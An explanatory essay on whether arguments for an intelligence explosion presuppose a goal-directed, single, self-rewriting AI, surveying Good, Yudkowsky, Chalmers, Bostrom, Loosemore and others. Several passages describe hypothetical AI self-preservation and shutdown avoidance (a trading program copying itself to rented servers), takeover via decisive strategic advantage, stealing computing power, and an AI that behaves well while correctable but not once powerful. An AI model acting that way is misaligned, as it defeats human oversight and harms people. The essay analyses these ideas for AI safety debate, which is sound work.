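# Does the argument for an intelligence explosion assume a particular kind of AI?

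## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean for it to assume an architecture?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, each improvement helps produce the next, and capability rises very fast as a result. The idea dates from the early 1960s, when machines could contribute almost nothing to their own design. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI systems now help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, and that leading companies increasingly talk of having AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. One objection is that the idea presupposes a particular kind of AI, usually a single goal-directed machine that rewrites its own program, when advanced AI could take many other forms.

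### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord points out, Good left implicit that the process has to repeat. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work in general, including AI research.

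Good committed to very little about the machine's design. He assumed an artificial neural network only "for definiteness", and declined to guess what principles later machines would work on.

The reasoning has a gap, though, because a machine that could design a better one will not do so unless something sets it to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same idea, Good (1962) had people do this. They train the machine, explain to it how it is built, and then "ask it to design" a bigger one that makes much better use of its resources. In both papers Good also considered a machine that refuses to design a better one, out of selfishness or for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine could improve itself instead. Good thus treated an AI with aims of its own as a possible obstacle to the explosion.

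More recent definitions still involve AI building better AI, but they don't require a single machine to do it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses the term for a rapid increase in AI capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems.

### Recursive self-improvement and take-off

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. For example, a company's language model might help its engineers write better training software, which produces a better language model, which then helps the engineers more than the old one did. This is already such a loop, even though no program has changed its own code. Ord uses the term for cases ranging from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. *From AGI to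 ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), likewise uses "self" to mean only that the process of improvement feeds back into itself.

Other researchers draw the line more tightly. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, write a single step of improvement as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is the thing being improved at version $k$, $\Phi_k$ is feedback on how well it works (such as test results or human ratings), and $I_k$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. Improvement is recursive in their sense only if the improver itself also improves. For example, a program that tunes a chess engine every night by one fixed method improves the engine repeatedly but not recursively. The improvement would be recursive if the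 program also found better tuning methods.

An explosion needs recursive self-improvement, and looser definitions can hide how demanding that is. In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judged in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system had convincingly achieved it. Their paper is about programs that improve themselves on their own, but the improver in the equation could be either a program or a whole laboratory of programs and people.

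Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. For example, take-off would be fast if an AI matched a competent engineer in January and outperformed every research institute on Earth by March, and slow if the same change took thirty years. Writers put the boundaries in different places, so two people who disagree about whether take-off will be fast may only be defining "fast" differently. According to the forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days and called a passage of months or years "moderate". In *AI takeoff*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a "hard" take-off can last for months.

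### Agents and their goals

Another group of ideas concerns how an advanced AI would behave, and these ideas involve goals. A goal-directed agent is a system that pursues an aim by choosing actions for their expected effect on the world. For example, suppose a user asks a program for the cheapest way to reach Lisbon by Friday, and it compares fares, buys a ticket and rebooks when the airline cancels. That program is, in a small way, a goal-directed agent. It need not feel anything, since even homing missiles, as Good remarked in 1962, behave as if they were motivated.

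A utility function is a mathematical way of writing down an aim. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that follows it picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The expected utility of an action is the average of the numbers $U(o)$, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to outcome $o$. Suppose a factory controller's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. A safe setting yields 100 for certain, and a risky setting yields 300 with probability one half and otherwise none. The expected utilities are 100 and 150, so the controller picks the risky setting. A cautious manager might have preferred the certain 100, but this utility function gives no weight to caution. Many systems that pursue an aim contain no such formula.

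Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed two theses about artificial agents. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. A brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis concerns whether such a machine is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that people would respect.

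Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that calculates digits of pi will each get further if it is still running next year, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future, because only such an agent gains anything by being around later. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent or that has no such goal.

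### What "architecture" means in this debate

In machine learning, "architecture" usually refers to the design of a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. In the debate over the intelligence explosion, it refers more broadly to how an AI system is organised, including whether it has goals, whether it is one system or many, and whether it changes itself. Genewein and colleagues use the word this way when they write that discussion of superintelligence "often assumes an inherently agentic architecture". They use "agentic" to mean planning autonomously and pursuing long-range goals.

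The design of the network does not settle any of this, because the same network can be used in different ways. Liu and colleagues distinguish the foundation model, which is the trained network, from the "harness", which is the software around it that supplies memory, tools and a procedure for working through a task. A model that is only given a question answers it and stops. The same model behaves like an agent when a harness keeps it working on a project for a week with a budget to spend, and ten thousand copies of it with different jobs look more like a firm.

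Critics say the argument for an intelligence explosion makes three assumptions about how the AI is organised. One, the goal assumption, is that the AI is a goal-directed agent. An "oracle", a system that answers questions but pursues no goals of its own, would be a counterexample if it could be as capable as such an agent. Someone could ask it to design a better AI, and it would do nothing between questions.

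The single-system assumption is that the decisive capability belongs to one AI system rather than being spread across many systems, firms and people. It would be false if rival companies sold thousands of programs that each sped up some part of chip design or software research but could do little alone. The boundary between one system and many is blurry. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...". Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI systems as one possible route to superintelligence, and such a collective might be centrally directed or work like a market. For the critics' purposes, central direction seems to matter more than the number of machines.

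The self-modification assumption is that a system improves by rewriting itself, not through a research process that builds new systems. The purest example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. By contrast, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a whole AI research system, which consists of the AI models that help with research and the processes for generating, evaluating, training and deploying their successors. Eric Drexler built an account of advanced AI around this kind of research.

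Self-modification is also distinct from improvement. Zhang and colleagues, following a classification by Roman Yampolskiy, give the example of polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without necessarily performing better. A laboratory can get a better AI by training a new model from scratch, without any system modifying itself. The three assumptions can hold separately. A single agent with a goal could hire human engineers to build its successor, and many programs without goals could each rewrite their own code.

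### Speed and aims

Writers on the subject often conflate the claim that AI progress could become very fast with the claim that it would produce an agent with its own aims. Either could be true without the other.

A laboratory could have a program that takes in a description of a training method and prints a better one. People would read the printout, carry out the training and so obtain the next version of the program. If each version doubled the pace of the laboratory's work, successive rounds could take twelve months, six months, three months and six weeks. The four rounds would then take less than two years, instead of four years at the original pace. Whether research could speed up like this, and for how long, is a question for growth equations. But if it did, the claim about speed would be true even though the program pursued no goal and printed only when someone asked it to.

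A trading program could buy and sell shares to increase a balance, and copy itself to rented servers so that nobody can shut it down. Suppose it never got better at trading. The claim about aims would be true of this program, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

Not all worries about an explosion depend on the claim about aims. Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, and only one involves an AI acting on its own purpose. In that case, a single unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with its makers', might deliberately corrupt all its successors. The other reasons would apply even to machines with no aims. Capabilities might outrun safety research and public understanding, society might lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, and the leading developer might pull so far ahead of its rivals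 that it takes everything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly list AI takeover as one "grand challenge" alongside highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power, so completely refuting the claim about aims would remove only one worry from their list.

### What the objection has to show

An assumption about architecture damages the argument for an intelligence explosion only if the argument uses it as a premise, the argument's proponents have not defended it, and the conclusion fails without it. A critic has to show all three. Finding a self-rewriting agent somewhere in the literature or describing another kind of AI is not enough.

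Good mentions a neural network, but his argument would work equally well with any other machine that is good at design. This shows why an argument should count as assuming an architecture only if its reasoning uses that architecture.

A premise that someone has argued for is not an unexamined assumption, even if the argument is poor. Genewein and colleagues accept that very high capability without agency is possible in theory. They still expect the most consequential systems to be autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive and developers are under pressure to reduce it. A critic can dispute that forecast about incentives, but it is an argument for expecting autonomy.

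The hardest part is probably showing that the conclusion fails without the assumed architecture, since a weaker premise may support it just as well. If an author describes one machine that rewrites itself, but ten thousand programs in a research company would produce the same acceleration, the example is poorly chosen but the claim about speed survives. The argument for self-preservation, however, requires an agent with a goal about the future. Even a sound argument about such agents doesn't extend to every capable AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that greater control over resources might help a system achieve some other objective, depending on the system and its constraints, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

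## Which of the classic arguments depend on a goal-directed agent?

Good's argument took up one paragraph. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher David Chalmers and Bostrom gave fuller versions, which differ a good deal in what they assume about the machine. Their reasoning about how fast intelligence would grow mostly does not depend on the machine having goals of its own. Goals become essential later, when they ask whether the result would be dangerous.

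### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's early work fits the critics' description best. Its subject is "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* page defines as a general AI that improves by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) divides any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture is only "weakly" self-improving, because the stock of knowledge grows while the brains working on it stay much the same. A seed AI would be "strongly" self-improving, because its discoveries about programming would make it a better programmer. Yudkowsky described such a process as a mind with access to its own source code, so his account makes both the single-system and self-modification assumptions.

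Programmers still do much of the work in this account. At the earliest stage, the AI achieves no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Later it improves a few of its own components, and then it takes over a significant share of the work while the programmers supply nearly all the creative progress. After that, it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. Growth then continues without them only if each round of improvement reveals enough new improvements to reach the next round.

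Yudkowsky also gave a reason for the single-system assumption, the expectation of one large mind. People solve hard problems in groups because no single brain can grow beyond a certain size, but an AI could add more hardware. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. His argument leaves open whether a large AI would function as one mind.

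The self-modification assumption seems easier to drop. Strong self-improvement only requires that the improver gets better, and a laboratory that keeps replacing its research AI with a better one meets that condition.

Goals are harder to separate from this account, because Yudkowsky counted planning as part of intelligence. He wrote that intelligence "in the fully human sense" requires reasoning backward from a desired outcome to the actions that would produce it. A very intelligent machine could therefore plan towards a goal, but someone else could supply that goal, such as a faster training program, and the feedback loop would work equally well. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already treated the machine's own goals as a separate problem, which was how to design "benevolent goal architectures".

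### Extending the method

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in numbered premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

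The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which copies a brain's workings in software, isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is extendible, because if a learning algorithm produces a human-level AI, its designers can improve the algorithm and train for longer to get a more intelligent system. The AI itself doesn't need to do anything at this step, so none of the three assumptions is needed.

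At the step from AI+ to AI++, the machines do the designing. Each system creates a more intelligent successor, so no program has to rewrite itself. The step relies on a "proportionality thesis", according to which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. To meet the complaint that intelligence is not a single measurable thing, Chalmers also gave a version that does without it. Let $G(x)$ be some narrower capacity of system $x$, such as programming ability, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of $G$ in any system that $x$ could create. Suppose that people ($AI_0$) can create a system $AI_1$ that is $\delta$ times as good at programming as they are, with $\delta$ greater than 1. Suppose also that, from there on, any gain in $G$ brings at least a proportionate gain in $G'$. Then

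$$G'(AI_1) \ge \delta\, G'(AI_0) \ge \delta\, G(AI_1)$$

The second inequality holds because people were able to create $AI_1$. $AI_1$ can therefore create a system at least $\delta$ times as good as itself, and the same reasoning applies to every later generation. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as good as people. If the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the systems level off at about 21 per cent better than people.

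The derivation concerns only how good each system is at a task. A program that prints excellent code on request has a value of $G$, and so does a research department. Another premise links $G$ to the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it doesn't mention goals either.

Motivation matters because a system may never use a capacity it has. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an explosion were "motivational defeaters": people might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might not want successors. A proponent could answer that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating still better systems would be enough. Chalmers allowed that this might be right if such a system came first, but otherwise other AI+ systems might restrain it. This answer relies on both the goal assumption and the single-system assumption. A proponent could instead answer that a company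 that wants a better product also has a motive to build the next system.

Chalmers assumed that AI systems have "goals, desires, and preferences" only when he turned to how to make the outcome good. He called this a working assumption and admitted that it might be a sort of anthropomorphism. Just before making it, he considered AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He doubted that such AI was feasible, said that any explosion involving it would be limited, and expected that someone would eventually build autonomous AI anyway.

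That last remark makes speed depend on goals, but Chalmers hardly argues for it. He was discussing systems with abilities deliberately restricted by their designers, and he seems to have counted a lack of goals as one of the restrictions. His own derivation requires ability and someone willing to use it, but not autonomy.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers again defined the explosion without mentioning goals, as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the hypothesis, describes it as a claim about the growing intelligence of "artificial agents", which is narrower than Chalmers's premises require.

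### Growth and preferences

Yudkowsky's account in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was much broader than his earlier work on seed AI. He asked how much further improvement a system gets by putting its improvements back into improving itself. He compared this with a nuclear reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to $k$ more. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. For AI, the question is whether "an AI trying to self-improve, or a global population of AIs" could pass the equivalent of $k = 1$.

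Yudkowsky wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. He counted an AI or a population of AIs as improving itself if it rewrote its own code, wrote an entirely new AI, built a better chip factory or earned money to rent more servers. The paper therefore does not assume that the AI is a single system or that it modifies itself. Yudkowsky did expect one AI to pull ahead of all others, mainly because he expected very large returns, but he defended this prediction against the economist Robin Hanson rather than assuming it.

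Yudkowsky also separated the question of growth from what an AI would want. An AI might prefer not to improve as fast as it could, but he proposed setting that possibility aside and asking how fast a rational agency could improve if it tried. He then listed four theses: the intelligence explosion thesis, the orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis and the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values are too complicated to reduce to a simple instruction such as "make humans happy".

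Only the intelligence explosion thesis is about growth, and Yudkowsky described it as the entire topic of the paper. The other three theses are about what goals an AI would have and whether people could give it the right ones. He concluded from all four that a great deal depends on the design of the first AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion. He also noted that a hard take-off could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

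Yudkowsky's account of the intelligence explosion does not fully separate growth from agency. He added that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future, which assumes one leading system with preferences. He also argued that uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, whereas a rational agency looks for ways around obstacles, which might include stealing computing power. Such an agency would grow faster than a passive program. But he was using "rational agency" as economists do, to cover firms as well as individuals and machines, and a firm with no autonomous AI also looks for cheaper chips and better methods. The growth argument needs somebody to pursue improvement, but that could be the people who run the research.

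### Bostrom's formula and Bostrom's danger

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the growth question into a formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is "optimisation power", the design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. $R$ is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose recalcitrance stays constant. If people supply a constant amount of effort, intelligence grows linearly. If the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes exponential. Recalcitrance that rises quickly enough would still hold growth back.

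Optimisation power in Bostrom's formula includes effort from the system, the project building it and the rest of the world, so the formula applies whether or not the system has goals. Bostrom pictured a crossover point after which the system would contribute most of the effort towards its own improvement. But a firm whose programs designed their replacements would follow the same curve if the programs' combined ability fed back into the work in the same way.

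Bostrom also discussed routes to superintelligence other than AI. These were brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations linking people, though he thought that full superintelligence might plausibly come first from AI. A network of people is neither a single machine nor a program that rewrites itself. The worry about alien goals is also weaker on some of these routes, since Chalmers expected enhanced or emulated humans to keep roughly the values of the people they came from.

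*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, reconstructs the book's argument for danger in four premises. The first is that superintelligence is likely within decades or centuries. The second is that some superintelligent agent is then likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no power on Earth could stop it. The third is that this agent would probably take most of the resources in the accessible universe for its own purposes, and the fourth is that those purposes would probably conflict with human values.

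The prediction that superintelligence will arrive does not depend on any of the three assumptions. The single-system assumption first matters for the claim that one contender would gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom argued that a fast take-off makes this more likely because rivals are less likely to go through one at the same time, but the winner could in principle be a government or a company that used AI without goals. The goal assumption is essential to the claim that a machine would take resources for its own purposes. To support that claim, Bostrom needed orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which his growth formula did not require.

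The same post raises the objection that the formula treats intelligence as a single number. If intelligence means the whole range of human abilities, there may be no such number. If it means something like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be bad at designing AI. One commenter replied that an AI could improve along several dimensions at once. Chalmers avoids much of the difficulty by measuring the relevant skill directly, but he still has to show that other important abilities would improve along with it.

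### Do speed and danger need different kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a related objection to the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the range of abilities that humans have, only greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow.

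They think that using general intelligence in both premises does not help, because humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to value only paperclips could come to see this as a mistake, so a machine that exceeded humans in virtually every field should be able to do the same.

Using instrumental intelligence in both premises creates another difficulty. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, is no threat because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think so far outside the game could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they call the line between these thoughts "arbitrary".

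The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but denies that it would usually change them. Suppose a machine built to maximise paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

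There are exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip in reach unless the machine adopts the other goal, and promise to preserve $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch, because switching would leave more paperclips. Häggström concludes that reflection on goals is itself instrumental, so both premises can use the same notion of intelligence.

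He gives a similar answer about the Go program. It could consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, and killing everyone doesn't reduce that number, the thought is false, and a highly intelligent machine is good at rejecting false thoughts.

Häggström grants that there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel bound to act on. He doubts that all of this is true but does not rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. He also concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal.

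The reply seems sound for a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal. Being able to think about morality does not by itself give a machine a motive to be moral, and the commenter on the 2018 critique made the same point about people, noting that some very intelligent people have appalling aims. But this defence confirms that the argument for danger assumes an agent with a final goal that survives reflection. Chalmers had already noted that discussions of AI tend to assume that goals are independent of reasoning, and that it is not obvious that every AI, or even every human, works this way.

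Such a machine could be possible but unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, objects that people move from the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour to a much stronger claim about how probable hostile AI is. An estimate of the danger also has to account for how developers train systems and which goals, if any, the training produces.

None of this weakens the argument about speed much. Müller and Cannon combine the arrival of superintelligence and the loss of human control in a single premise, but Chalmers's derivation needs only the arrival of superintelligence. A machine that was excellent at programming and wise enough to abandon a goal such as making paperclips could still design a better successor. Its wisdom could slow progress if it led the machine to refuse, but even then people might use another system.

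Danger can also arise without an explosion. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, even without superintelligence. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should be framed around an explosion. He complained in November that almost all of them centred on whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. The arguments he collected from both sides concern diminishing returns, the rising cost of research, how much AI is already accelerating work at the AI company Anthropic, and whether AI research, like mathematics, has answers that a machine can check. All of these arguments are about how fast AI will improve, and none depends on what goals an AI would have.

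## Do the warnings apply only to machines with explicitly written goals?

The argument for danger assumes an agent that keeps its final goal after reflecting on it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought it assumed something much narrower, a machine that reasons in formal logic from goals written down for it. Loosemore (2014) called this design "Canonical Logical AI" in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* and argued that the best-known warnings describe weaknesses of that design, not of intelligent machines in general.

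### Two ways to build a mind

In a Canonical Logical AI, each basic symbol has a clear meaning on its own and stands for something in the world, such as a person or a hospital. Rules combine the symbols into statements, give each statement a degree of truth, and derive new statements in ways that preserve truth. The symbols have no hidden internal mechanisms that could make combinations of them behave unpredictably. A separate goal system holds goals written in the same language, breaks them into steps, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Loosemore allowed such a machine to use a neural network for a job like vision, as long as its core was logical.

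His alternative was a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", made of many small units that may mean nothing individually. Each unit keeps changing its state to fit weak constraints between it and other units, until the whole system settles. A constraint is weak if the system can violate it when enough other constraints conflict with it. Reading a smudged word works roughly like this. The reader uses the surviving letters, the rules of spelling and the sense of the sentence as clues, and settles on the word that fits most of them, even if one letter looks wrong.

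Loosemore expected motivation in such a system to work the same way. The system would have a great many associations between happiness and things like consent, injury and what people say they want, rather than a single instruction to maximise happiness, so one faulty association would have little effect on what it did.

Loosemore counted about seven billion human beings as swarm relaxation intelligences, and no logical machines working at a human level. This is decent evidence that general intelligence doesn't require an explicit utility function. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because some people commit murder. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, acknowledged that nobody had yet built a complete artificial system of this kind.

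### The dopamine drip

Loosemore's main example comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Suppose the computer works out that pleasure depends on brain chemistry, and that a drip would increase it more cheaply and reliably than better housing or medicine. It announces its plan, people are horrified, and it goes ahead anyway.

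Loosemore thinks the last step depends on the peculiar assumption that the machine would treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The programmers could point out that the machine's reasoning sometimes goes wrong, and that a plan to force people into something they hate is an obvious example, but the machine would carry on regardless. It might be only 90 per cent sure of a conclusion, but once it had reached one, it would ignore the context.

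A superintelligent machine would know that abstract concepts are vague, that new information can overturn old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore argues that no coherent intelligence could know all this and still act as if it were infallible. He predicts that even a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system.

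Loosemore was right that the writers he criticised had a particular kind of goal system in mind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) specified "a future AI goal architecture realized by a utility function". But a utility function doesn't have to consist of symbols with fixed meanings. A trained neural network could compute the utilities, as one does in a scenario that Loosemore attacked.

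### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. In a draft chapter five years later, Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore later called this objection quite reasonable.

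Yudkowsky replied in an email to Hibbard that June that the AI could easily tell the two apart. He thought the important question was whether it would classify them as its designers wanted. He imagined training an AI on three pictures of human smiles, labelled positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. The AI later encounters 18 new pictures, including two human smiles and three smileys.

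There are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, ways to sort the new pictures into positive and negative, all consistent with the training labels. Most are absurd, and no sensible learning method would choose them. But "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" are both simple rules, and the 15 pictures give no reason to prefer either. A more intelligent learner would face the same problem, because the missing information is about what the designers want.

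Yudkowsky also used a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to detect the weather. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photographs.

Hibbard complained in an email that Yudkowsky had picked a weak system that failed for trivial reasons and had not shown a general problem. By then Hibbard no longer wanted the AI's way of recognizing happiness to be fixed. He wanted the AI to keep learning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement reinforcing the right answers. People could then object the first time it counted a smiley as a happy person.

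Yudkowsky answered that the AI might instead make tiny speakers that played sounds of approval. He had also argued, in an earlier email, that correction could come too late. While the AI is weak, it can't cover the galaxy with smileys, so nobody has a chance to mark this as wrong. Once it is superintelligent, it can make enough smileys to outweigh any number of human frowns.

The exchange shows that intelligence alone isn't enough for a machine to know which of several goals its designers had in mind, but not how often training would give it the wrong one. More varied training examples would help, and people would have time to correct mistakes if the AI became powerful gradually. Yudkowsky's point about timing is therefore strongest if take-off is fast.

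The example is also a problem for Loosemore. The smiley AI's mistake comes from what it learned, and a swarm core trained on the same 15 pictures would lack the same information. Loosemore could say that the AI still has a logical core, because his definition of a logical machine allows neural networks in supporting roles, but its logic did not cause the mistake.

### Knowing what people meant

Defenders of the warnings reply that a machine can doubt all its beliefs and still pursue the wrong goal. In the formula for expected utility, new evidence changes the probabilities $P(o \mid a)$ but not the utilities $U(o)$. When people protest against the drip, the machine learns that they hate the plan and that its programmers meant something else. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it judges this by the goal it already has, so it understands what its programmers wanted but has no motive to do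 it. People can likewise know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children, and still use contraception without feeling they have contradicted themselves.

Loosemore proposed adding "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and worried that a machine designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why the machine wouldn't check with them before rewiring their brains. He thought that it would skip the check only if efficiency took priority over everything else, and that designers could easily give efficiency a low priority.

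This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's example, since a rule to ask permission is different from an instruction to maximise approval. But the machine would still need to know what counts as permission, and whether someone who was deceived or drugged has given it. That is a classification problem, like the one about smiles. A system with thousands of relevant associations might handle it well.

The remedy also undermines Loosemore's prediction that a badly designed machine would repair itself, because it depends on the designers adding the checking code. A machine that gives no weight to its makers' intentions has no reason to start when it finds out what they were. The designers would also have to get the code right before the machine is capable enough to help them.

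Another argument on Loosemore's side is that a machine that badly misunderstands happiness would presumably misunderstand much else, and so would be too incompetent to outwit anyone. This would be a good argument if the drip resulted from a misunderstanding. But a machine that measures success in dopamine succeeds by its own standards when it puts everyone on a drip, so it has no error to correct. It can still learn to predict how its guards will behave, because a wrong prediction is a failure by its own standards.

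Loosemore's case is strongest for a system that uses the same concepts to understand the world and to decide what to do. As its idea of happiness became richer, its aims might become richer too. The reply that a machine could know what we want without caring about it assumes that the goal stays separate from everything the machine learns. Some machines might work that way, but Loosemore was right to object when people treated this assumption about architecture as a fact about intelligence.

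### Goals that nobody wrote

Today's leading systems are neural networks, and in this respect they are closer to Loosemore's alternative than to his logical machine. They spread meaning across many units, and developers do not give a language model a written list of goals with a utility for every outcome. Matthew Barnett's forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think alignment is easier than they expected, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. Developers also use a model's own understanding of written principles to correct its behaviour during training, which somewhat resembles Loosemore's checking code.

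These successes count against the idea that a capable AI will naturally take instructions as literally as a genie in a story. They are also evidence that models can act on a user's intentions as well as understand them. But they mostly come from situations where people can still notice mistakes and retrain the model. In 2006, Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that behaves well under those conditions but badly once it is much more powerful.

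Neural networks also differ from the system Loosemore imagined. Training usually adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve an explicit score. The trained network may not pursue that score, or any single goal, but training on a badly chosen score can still produce the wrong behaviour. Any resulting aim would be spread across billions of weights, making it much harder for the network's makers to read than the written goals of a logical machine.

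More recent warnings also cover AI whose goals aren't explicitly written. In the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". A summary of the book in AI Frontiers compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about its DNA. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of people's taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors eat well but led to junk food once people had the technology to make it. He similarly expects that current AI's helpfulness probably won't carry over to more powerful systems.

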